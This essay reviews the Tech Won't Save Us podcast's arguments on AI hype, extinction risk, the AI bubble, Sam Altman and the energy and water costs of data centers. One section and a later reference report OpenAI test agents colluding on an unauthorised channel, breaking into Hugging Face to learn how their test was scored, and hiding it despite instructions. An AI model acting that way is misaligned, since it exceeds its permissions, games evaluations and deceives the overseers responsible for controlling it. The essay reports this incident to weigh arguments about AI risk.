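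Torres's position is quite far from Marx's. Marx compared Kurzweil's forecasts to those of preachers who keep postponing the apocalypse, and treats existential risk as a story that suits tech leaders. Torres thinks the danger is real but that superintelligence is a long way off. That position relies on a forecast, and AI has advanced quickly since Torres made it.

A ban may also require the kind of force that Torres had criticized others for accepting. Torres told Marx that people like Yudkowsky are "super dangerous" because they would accept military strikes, even at the risk of nuclear war, to stop AGI. Brennan asks how Torres would enforce a moratorium without some threat of force, a question that is harder to avoid if the ban is permanent and worldwide.

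### "Rogue" AI and the Hugging Face break-in

By 2026 the show had shifted its argument from the history of these ideas to how they are used. In episode 356, *Don't Fear the "Rogue" AI*, Marx and Salvaggio discuss how stories of an all-powerful AI, and the regulations that companies propose in response, make it harder to push for "real solutions" to the harms of generative AI. The episode notes also say that rogue AI stories keep spreading while tech companies' "poor systems management" causes problems around the web. Those words link to a CBC report on the most serious such incident so far.

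In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

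Much of this fits Marx's description. OpenAI built the test, failed to isolate the agents and didn't stop them in time. The agents weren't trying to conquer anything, and calling them "rogue" can make a company's failure sound unavoidable. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in November.

But poor management doesn't explain why the agents did what they did once they had the chance. Leigh Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, points out that people had explicitly told the agents not to access the web, and that the agents tried to hide what they had done. AI safety researchers have long worried that a system would pursue a goal by means its developers had forbidden and then hide it. If a leading company can't contain the agents it has now, that seems like a reason to fear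 more capable ones, even if poor management is to blame.

Surprisingly, Andreessen also says that established companies design AI rules to protect their own position, as Marx explained in episode 198. Marx noted that Andreessen has money at stake because he invests in their smaller competitors. The worry is reasonable, since a licence that costs millions to obtain could well suit a company that has billions. But it applies much less to proposals that the companies didn't write. It's hard to see, for example, what OpenAI would gain from a bill Phillips describes, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar are planning. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI research until the US had strict safety rules.

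Marx's best example of distraction comes from Britain. In 2023 the Conservative government presented itself as a leader in regulating the AI risks that longtermists worry about. Within weeks, the deputy prime minister promised an AI "hit squad" to reduce the number of public servants. The example doesn't show that the government would have treated its staff better if nobody had mentioned extinction.

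### Are the warnings marketing?

Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who say their products could wipe out humanity are really saying that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Some on the left call this "criti-hype", criticism that advertises a product by exaggerating its power. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, likewise calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else.

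Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. Newport wants to show how absurd the companies' warnings are. But the comparison is also a problem for Seymour's argument, because such an announcement would badly hurt truck sales. Seymour could answer that nobody wants a flammable truck, whereas the ability that might make AI dangerous also makes it valuable, so an investor might hear a warning about superintelligence and decide to buy shares.

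This explanation works better for chief executives than for the people who leave, since people rarely give up a good job to advertise the employer they are leaving. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Brian Merchant (2026) recounts in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* that Coxon said almost everyone at Anthropic and OpenAI sees a decent chance that their AI could "kill us all" by the end of the decade. Coxon added that the companies weren't acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken".

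Outsiders have gone further. In October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). In November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reports that the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so the statement is hard to see as marketing for the company.

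Companies may still profit from the fear, since a sincere warning can also help the business. Seymour is probably right about some executives and investors. But companies can also profit from fear of a real danger, as burglar alarm companies do. To find out whether AI could cause a catastrophe, we have to look at what the systems do and how well anyone can control them.

### A divided left

Many people on the left share Marx's view, but many others now reject it. In late April 2026, Sanders hosted a panel on AI's existential threat with the physicist Max Tegmark, the AI researcher David Krueger and two Chinese experts. Sanders said that the richest people in the world were building "a runaway train with no brakes", and he called for an international treaty.

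In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, Bender and Hanna (2026) played clips of the panel and attacked it for an hour with their guest Nathalie Maréchal, a policy researcher. Maréchal objected to Sanders's comparison with nuclear weapons, which exist and have no will of their own. She said superintelligence is imaginary and that talk of its will excuses the people who build it. Hanna was frustrated that Sanders mentioned labour and data centers only in passing. Maréchal also warned that effective altruists were spending heavily on congressional primaries, which gives progressives a motive to ally with them.

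The complaint about money deserves an answer from anyone who takes the money. The complaint about blame is weaker, because Sanders blamed the companies in his opening remarks, as Bender partly admitted. Maréchal's claim of an "overwhelming scientific consensus" against the panel is wrong, given that the median AI researcher in the survey that Greaves and MacAskill cite put the risk at 5%. Bender also doubted that a treaty could work when private companies, not governments, build the technology. But in 1987 governments agreed to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals that private companies made.

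Krueger had told the panel that he was worried about agents, not chatbots. Bender replied that agents are just text generators connected to other software, so that "you can have random actions taken in the world". Less than three months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to break into Hugging Face. Their coordination suggests that they weren't acting randomly.

Jacobin published both sides that September. In Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), Garrison Lovely argued that AI does pose existential risks and that managing them means taking on the industry's concentrated power. Phillips answered Seymour's essay a day after it appeared. A week later, Branko Marcetic brought the discussion back to present harms in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026). Marcetic helps Marx's case by arguing that people who overestimate AI are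 more likely to use it in hospitals and wars before it is ready, and to believe it when it is wrong. Exaggerating what AI can do can therefore cause harm even when it is meant as a warning.

The Nation, the show's partner, is also divided. Two months before it posted Marx's conversation with Salvaggio, it ran David Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026), which told readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* leaves the question of extinction open and asks why, either way, ruthless private companies should have such power over the future.

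Merchant, one of Marx's regular guests, says AI will not exterminate the human race. But he thinks fear that it will may help the movement against big tech, because what the companies are really doing is bad enough. If he is right, the warnings could hurt the industry far more than they help it.

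## What does it say the AI industry sells, and at what cost?

On Tech Won't Save Us, Marx and the guests use "hype" for three different arguments: that AI can do less than its makers claim, that the business is a financial bubble, and that the good AI does isn't worth the harm. A listener can accept any one of these without the others. Each needs its own evidence, and some of that evidence has changed a lot since 2023.

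### What AI can do

In January 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out, Gebru told Marx in the episode *Don’t Fall for the AI Hype* that she thought of "artificial intelligence" mainly as a brand. The people trying to build AGI had the most money and were the loudest, she said, so they could present everything they made as a step towards AGI. She also thought that talk of a machine with a will of its own helped companies avoid blame. Maréchal made the same argument three years later.

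Bender explained the technical side on 13 April 2023, in the Tech Won't Save Us episode *ChatGPT Is Not Intelligent*. She had called language models "stochastic parrots" in a paper she wrote with Gebru and others, and Google fired Gebru in the dispute over it. The phrase means that a model strings words together according to patterns in its training text, without knowing what they refer to. In an earlier paper, Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded people and learns to imitate their messages. It can manage small talk. But when one of them writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

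This explained well why ChatGPT made things up so fluently, but it was a worse guide to what later systems would be able to do. Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote *Empire of AI*, told Marx in June 2025 that the models still broke down in mathematics and physics, where "companies have pretended that they're making huge gains." Marx ran the interview again in January 2026, and the quotation comes from StationLM's transcript of that replay.

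On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so text that merely sounds like mathematics wouldn't pass. Lean's community certified it the next day. Perhaps Claude still doesn't understand what a prime number is, as Bender could argue, but then a machine can do extraordinary mathematics without understanding, and its lack of understanding is a much weaker guide to what to expect from it.

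AI's results are more uneven in ordinary work. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents finished, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That was double the March figure but still less than half. The same month, NPR reported on a test in which 14% of chatbots' answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. So a company that sells a chatbot as a dependable adviser may well be guilty of hype. But The Nation's notes for Gebru's return in March 2025, *AI Hype Enters Its Geopolitics Era*, describe the industry's big promises as failing to materialise, and in mathematics AI has now done more than most companies were promising then.

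### Is it a bubble?

Marx called generative AI a financial bubble in October 2024 and compared it to cryptocurrencies. In September 2025, Merchant was a guest on The Nation's *Will AI Kill Your Job?* (2025) to discuss whether the bubble was about to burst. Introducing the Hao replay in January 2026, Marx conceded that it had "not popped in any meaningful sense". The notes for Tech Won't Save Us' *Too Much Computer* (2026), from 22 October, still include a prediction that the "overinflated bubble" will burst. None of these forecasts had a date, so two years without a crash don't refute them, but the delay should make Marx somewhat less confident.

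The losses are enormous. In *The Silicon Valley Bubble (Part 2)*, Zitron says OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 show $13.07 billion of revenue, $34 billion of spending, or $2.60 for every dollar of revenue, and a loss of $21 billion. When Marx made the claim in 2024, the reported loss was $5 billion a year.

Lovely (2026), in *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case*, argues that the same accounts are evidence against Zitron's case. OpenAI's total loss alone doesn't show whether the company can survive. If OpenAI makes money on its existing customers but spends more than that on developing the next model, it could survive by cutting development. If it loses money each time someone uses ChatGPT, adding customers increases its losses.

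Some of the industry's apparent profit also depends on the boom continuing. DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes an analysis that found Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia booked $69.2 billion in gains outside their normal business in the first quarter of 2026, mostly on paper. These gains raised the earnings of the S&P 500 by about 12%. In 2024, Marx had similarly noted that much of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI was reportedly credits for Microsoft's own cloud, so Microsoft was partly paying for its own sales.

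People do use AI, though. Fortune reported in December 2026 that a quarter of US businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures, and Gallup found that 16% of employees used it daily at work in the third quarter. Yet in McKinsey's August survey, only 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to the research group Epoch AI, so revenue has to grow very fast to keep up.

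I wouldn't bet heavily on a crash or against one. We would learn little about the technology from a crash, since investors lost fortunes on railways and the early internet, and both went on to change the world. Marx more or less agrees. He expects some generative AI to survive, and Hanna told him the data centers would survive too, because companies will look for another use for such expensive buildings.

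### Is it worth the harm?

Gebru focused on this in The Nation's *AI Hype Distracted Us From Real Problems* (January 2024), a conversation about how AI companies had shaped regulation and about the tech industry's ties to Israel's campaign in Gaza. Tech Won't Save Us links to reporting on OpenAI's lobbying to weaken the EU's AI Act and on Israel's use of AI to find more targets to bomb. These criticisms don't depend on AI being useless, since a targeting system that works as its makers intended may be worse than one that doesn't.

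Other guests worry about who makes decisions. Ali Alkhatib, who used to run a data ethics centre at the University of San Francisco, describes AI as a long political project to move life-changing decisions from people to machines. Dan McQuillan, a lecturer at Goldsmiths in London, says AI gives governments something to offer in place of properly funded hospitals and schools. Hanna gives more concrete examples, such as a company that wants software to make nurses' follow-up calls, and automated legal help for people who can't afford a lawyer. The legal help is less clearly a harm, because many of those people currently get none.

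There is some evidence on both sides. In *AI in Science*, a September 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, 637 scientists said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. Google sells AI, so it has an interest in that result. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, found in October that call center employment around the world had fallen 5.3% from its 2023 peak. In the middle-income countries it studied, workers who moved to other jobs usually took a pay cut. The time scientists save doesn't compensate those workers, a problem the Luddites' story also raised.

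The show's arguments are also in tension here. In a single interview, Hao said that the models were disappointing and that entry-level jobs were already disappearing because of them. Both can be true for a while if managers believe the advertising, but as AI gets better at a job, only the complaint about job losses grows stronger.

### Sam Altman and the pursuit of scale

Marx's distrust of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, goes back at least to August 2023, when Molly White came on the podcast to discuss his cryptocurrency project, Worldcoin. Worldcoin scans people's irises with a metal orb and gives them digital proof that they are human. According to the notes for the episode, *Pondering the Orb w/ Molly White*, the plan would supposedly protect us from AI. Altman was therefore offering a way to tell people from machines while helping to fill the internet with convincing fakes. The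 notes also say that Kenya had shut the project down, and they link to investigations into Worldcoin's treatment of people in poor countries.

Marx linked Altman's brief removal that November to the split between people who fear AGI and people who want it quickly. Hao added that Altman had managed to belong to both camps. When she asked members of each camp whether he was one of them, both groups said yes.

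In her account, Altman is very good at spotting what OpenAI lacks at a given moment. In 2015 it lacked researchers and couldn't match Google's salaries, so it offered them a nonprofit with a noble mission. About a year and a half later, its leaders decided that the way to be first was to scale up existing techniques. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, believed that enough computation could reproduce human intelligence, and Altman had spent years at a startup accelerator telling founders to make their plans many times bigger. OpenAI needed money to scale, so in 2019 it created a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft.

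Training bigger models on more text requires bigger data centers. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every word fragment in the training text. A model with ten times the parameters, trained on ten times the text, therefore needs a hundred times as many operations. Companies split the work among many thousands of chips, which sit close together because they must exchange results constantly. The site needs a huge amount of electricity and a way to remove the heat. In 2024 Marx thought it remarkable that Elon Musk's company xAI expected its Memphis data center to draw 150 megawatts. By September 2026, Epoch AI put xAI's Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts.

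Hao told Marx in 2025 that OpenAI had "run out of their scaling rope". She cited a survey in which 75% of AI researchers thought AGI would need new techniques. The researchers may have been right, but progress didn't stall. METR calculated in November 2026 that OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly its base models predict unseen text, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous few years. That is faster than scaling alone should allow, so better methods probably account for much of the improvement, though the companies also kept scaling.

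The scale of AI training harms workers in ways that are easy to miss. OpenAI trained its models on text from all over the internet, far too much for anyone to clean, and then paid workers in Kenya to help build a filter for the models' output. They read and sorted descriptions of violence and child abuse. One of them, Mophat Okinyi, changed so much that his wife left with his stepdaughter, and he hadn't known how to explain his job to her. Hao says nobody needed to do this work, because researchers were finding that small, clean datasets could produce quite powerful models.

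In The Intercept (2026) she goes further and says there is a clear path to AI's benefits without its "colossal cost". That is probably true of many narrow tools. But Claude is a large general model of the kind she opposes, so giving up scale would probably have meant giving up some of the benefits too. Building large models didn't require treating the Kenyan workers as OpenAI's contractors did, and money could have fixed that treatment.

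### Data Vampires

In October 2024 Marx released a four-part series on data centers. The first episode is about Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which dominate the cloud, the business of renting out computing power. Cecilia Rikap, an economist at University College London, argues that generative AI strengthens these companies even when a startup makes the popular product. Microsoft, for example, invested in OpenAI, got early access to its technology and could steer what it worked on. Companies that adopt AI also tend to rent more computing power from the same three firms.

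The second episode covers local opposition to data centers. In Ireland, Bríd Smith, a socialist member of parliament, introduced a bill in 2021 to stop new ones. It failed, with 50 votes in favour. In Spain, Meta had announced a €1.1 billion data center in Castilla-La Mancha, a very dry region. Aurora Gómez Delgado, of the group Your Cloud Is Drying My River, told Marx that local mayors think only as far as the next election, four years ahead, and find the promise of jobs hard to resist. Marx doesn't say how much water Meta would use there, so listeners can't judge whether fears about the water supply are justified.

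The Chilean case is better documented. In 2019 Google planned a data center in Cerrillos, a working-class part of Santiago. Residents read the company's technical report and found that the data center would use 169 litres of water a second during a drought. In a local referendum that December, 49% voted against the project and 38% for it. The vote wasn't binding, but the campaign delayed Google for years and made it agree to use less water.

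Generative AI's extra demand is the subject of the third episode. Luccioni explains that an ordinary search system matches a question to text that already exists, whereas a chatbot produces its answer a word at a time and uses more computing the longer it goes on. Her team found that answering questions this way took about 30 times as much energy. (She also suggests that ChatGPT uses 50,000 times as much as a pocket calculator, but says at once that she doesn't have the actual number.)

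In *Data Vampires*, Marx contrasts this with the companies' climate promises. Microsoft pledged in 2020 to remove more carbon than it emits by 2030, but its emissions rose 30% over the next three years. Google's rose 48% in five years. The companies lower their reported emissions by buying certificates for renewable power that someone generated elsewhere or at another time of day. Matthew Brander, an Edinburgh professor, compares buying them to paying a fitter colleague for the right to say that you cycled to work. The Guardian calculated that the real emissions from data centers belonging to Microsoft, Google, Meta and Apple were 662% higher than reported.

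In the last episode, Marx discusses what the people building AI believe. He quotes a 2017 blog post in which Altman said humans must either merge with machines or become a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and fade away. When the reporter Julia Black interviewed Altman, she asked how AI would change life for an average American and found that he couldn't really answer. Torres again discusses the longtermists and their ideas about digital people.

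Marx thinks these beliefs help explain why the industry will sacrifice so much for bigger data centers. They may well explain Altman's choices, but Rikap's account of the cloud business explains Amazon's and Microsoft's without them, since both companies rent out computers and so have a business reason to want more.

### Electricity

Marx told listeners in 2024 that data centers probably cause 2 or 3% of global emissions, about as much as flying. That is too high. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. Generating electricity causes roughly two-fifths of the carbon dioxide from energy, so data centers should cause around 0.6% of that carbon dioxide. Estimates of 2 or 3% usually cover all digital technology, including phones, laptops and networks.

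The agency expected data centers' electricity use to more than double by 2030, to just under 3% of the world's total. That would make it harder to cut emissions, but most emissions would still come from other sources.

Marx reports that data centers' share of Ireland's electricity use rose from 5% in 2015 to 21% in 2023, more than all the country's urban homes used. Companies cluster in Dublin for the low taxes and undersea cables, and they share a small national grid. Ireland has had repeated warnings of possible blackouts since 2020, and some firms that wanted to open there couldn't get a grid connection. Smith says 80% of new renewable power has gone to data centers, leaving little to replace fossil fuels in homes and transport.

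| | Share of a large total | Share in one place |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1.5% of the world's | 21% of Ireland's |
| Water | About 0.1% of US public supply | About a third of the supply in The Dalles, Oregon |

### Water

The pattern is the same with water, only more extreme. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that US data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons on site in the previous year. This comes to some 47 million gallons a day, while American public water systems supply about 39 billion. (The power plants that serve the data centers consumed about twelve times as much again, though mostly not from the public supply.)

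But The Dalles is a small city, and Google took about a third of its water, according to ITPro's *Google data centre soaks up a third of Oregon city's water supply*. The public learned this only after a 13-month legal fight. By 2024 the site was using 361 million gallons a year, as much as 3,700 houses, according to Portland State University (2026). Meta's data center in Prineville, also in Oregon, has more than four times the floor area but used 70 million gallons because it cools partly with air, so heavy water use is at least partly a choice. We can't tell which data center is more efficient, though, without knowing how much computing each one does and how much electricity Google's uses.

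*Empire of AI* contains a serious error about water use. Hao wrote that Google's planned data center in Cerrillos could use more than a thousand times as much water as the whole local population. In November 2025, Andy Masley, a blogger who ran an effective altruism group in Washington, pointed out that this couldn't be right. Marx's figure of 169 litres a second works out to 14.6 million litres a day, or 166 litres for each of the district's roughly 88,000 residents. A person uses about that much at home, so even at full capacity the data center would have used about as much water as the residents. Hao acknowledged the mistake, which came from confusing litres with cubic metres, and corrected it.

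Masley also objected to her use of a forecast that AI would need up to 1.7 trillion gallons of water by 2027. The forecast was for water withdrawn, and power plants return to the river most of what they withdraw. He is right about both numbers, and the mistakes matter because they made a local problem look like a global emergency. But a district has good reason to oppose a factory that would use as much water as the entire district during a drought, and the people of Cerrillos used the correct figure when they opposed theirs.

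### *Hyperscale* and what Marx wants instead

Marx (2026) expands the series into a book, *Hyperscale*, which came out in October. He argues that giant data centers aren't inevitable, and that companies chose them in a race for monopoly, hid much of the cost and left communities with little power to bargain. On his website for the book, he concludes that the greatest threat is "a global environmental disaster already in the making", not AI overlords. Data centers use too small a share of the world's electricity to support giving them so large a part in that disaster. His argument about corporate power and secrecy is stronger, and The Dalles and Memphis both support it.

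The review excerpts on the book's website are favourable. Kirkus calls the book "vigorously researched" and describes it as advocacy journalism, and the Financial Times, which longlisted it for its business book award, calls it polemical. Publishers Weekly found it persuasive. More surprisingly, so did the Daily Mail, a right-wing British newspaper, which praised a "well-argued case for action" against unregulated expansion. The warmest endorsements come from Klein, Merchant, Hao and Gebru, who have all been on the podcast.

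The Mail's review suggests that opposition to data centers has spread beyond the left. A Gallup poll cited by a student magazine at Goldsmiths found that seven in ten Americans oppose building AI data centers in their area.

Marx wants fewer data centers, though he says he doesn't want to abolish computers. He thinks society could manage with fewer if it gave up the mass collection of personal data for advertising, algorithms that decide who gets benefits or a visa, and apps that insert themselves into everything people do. He supports moratoriums like those in Ireland and Singapore, and wants residents to be able to refuse a project outright. He also wants countries to rely less on American companies, and has called for publicly minded computing to replace their products.

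He is wary of how governments have taken up that last idea. In January 2026 he complained that countries were using "digital sovereignty" to justify building their own versions of ChatGPT, whether or not anyone benefits.

Marx asks how much computing his alternative would need, but he doesn't give an estimate in the series. The answer matters because email, hospital records and video calls need data centers whoever owns them, and many small public ones could easily use more energy for the same work than a few enormous ones. If advertising and surveillance account for most of the demand, his plan could shrink the industry a lot. But if most of the growth now comes from people and businesses who want to use AI, he would have to persuade them to use less of it or outvote them.
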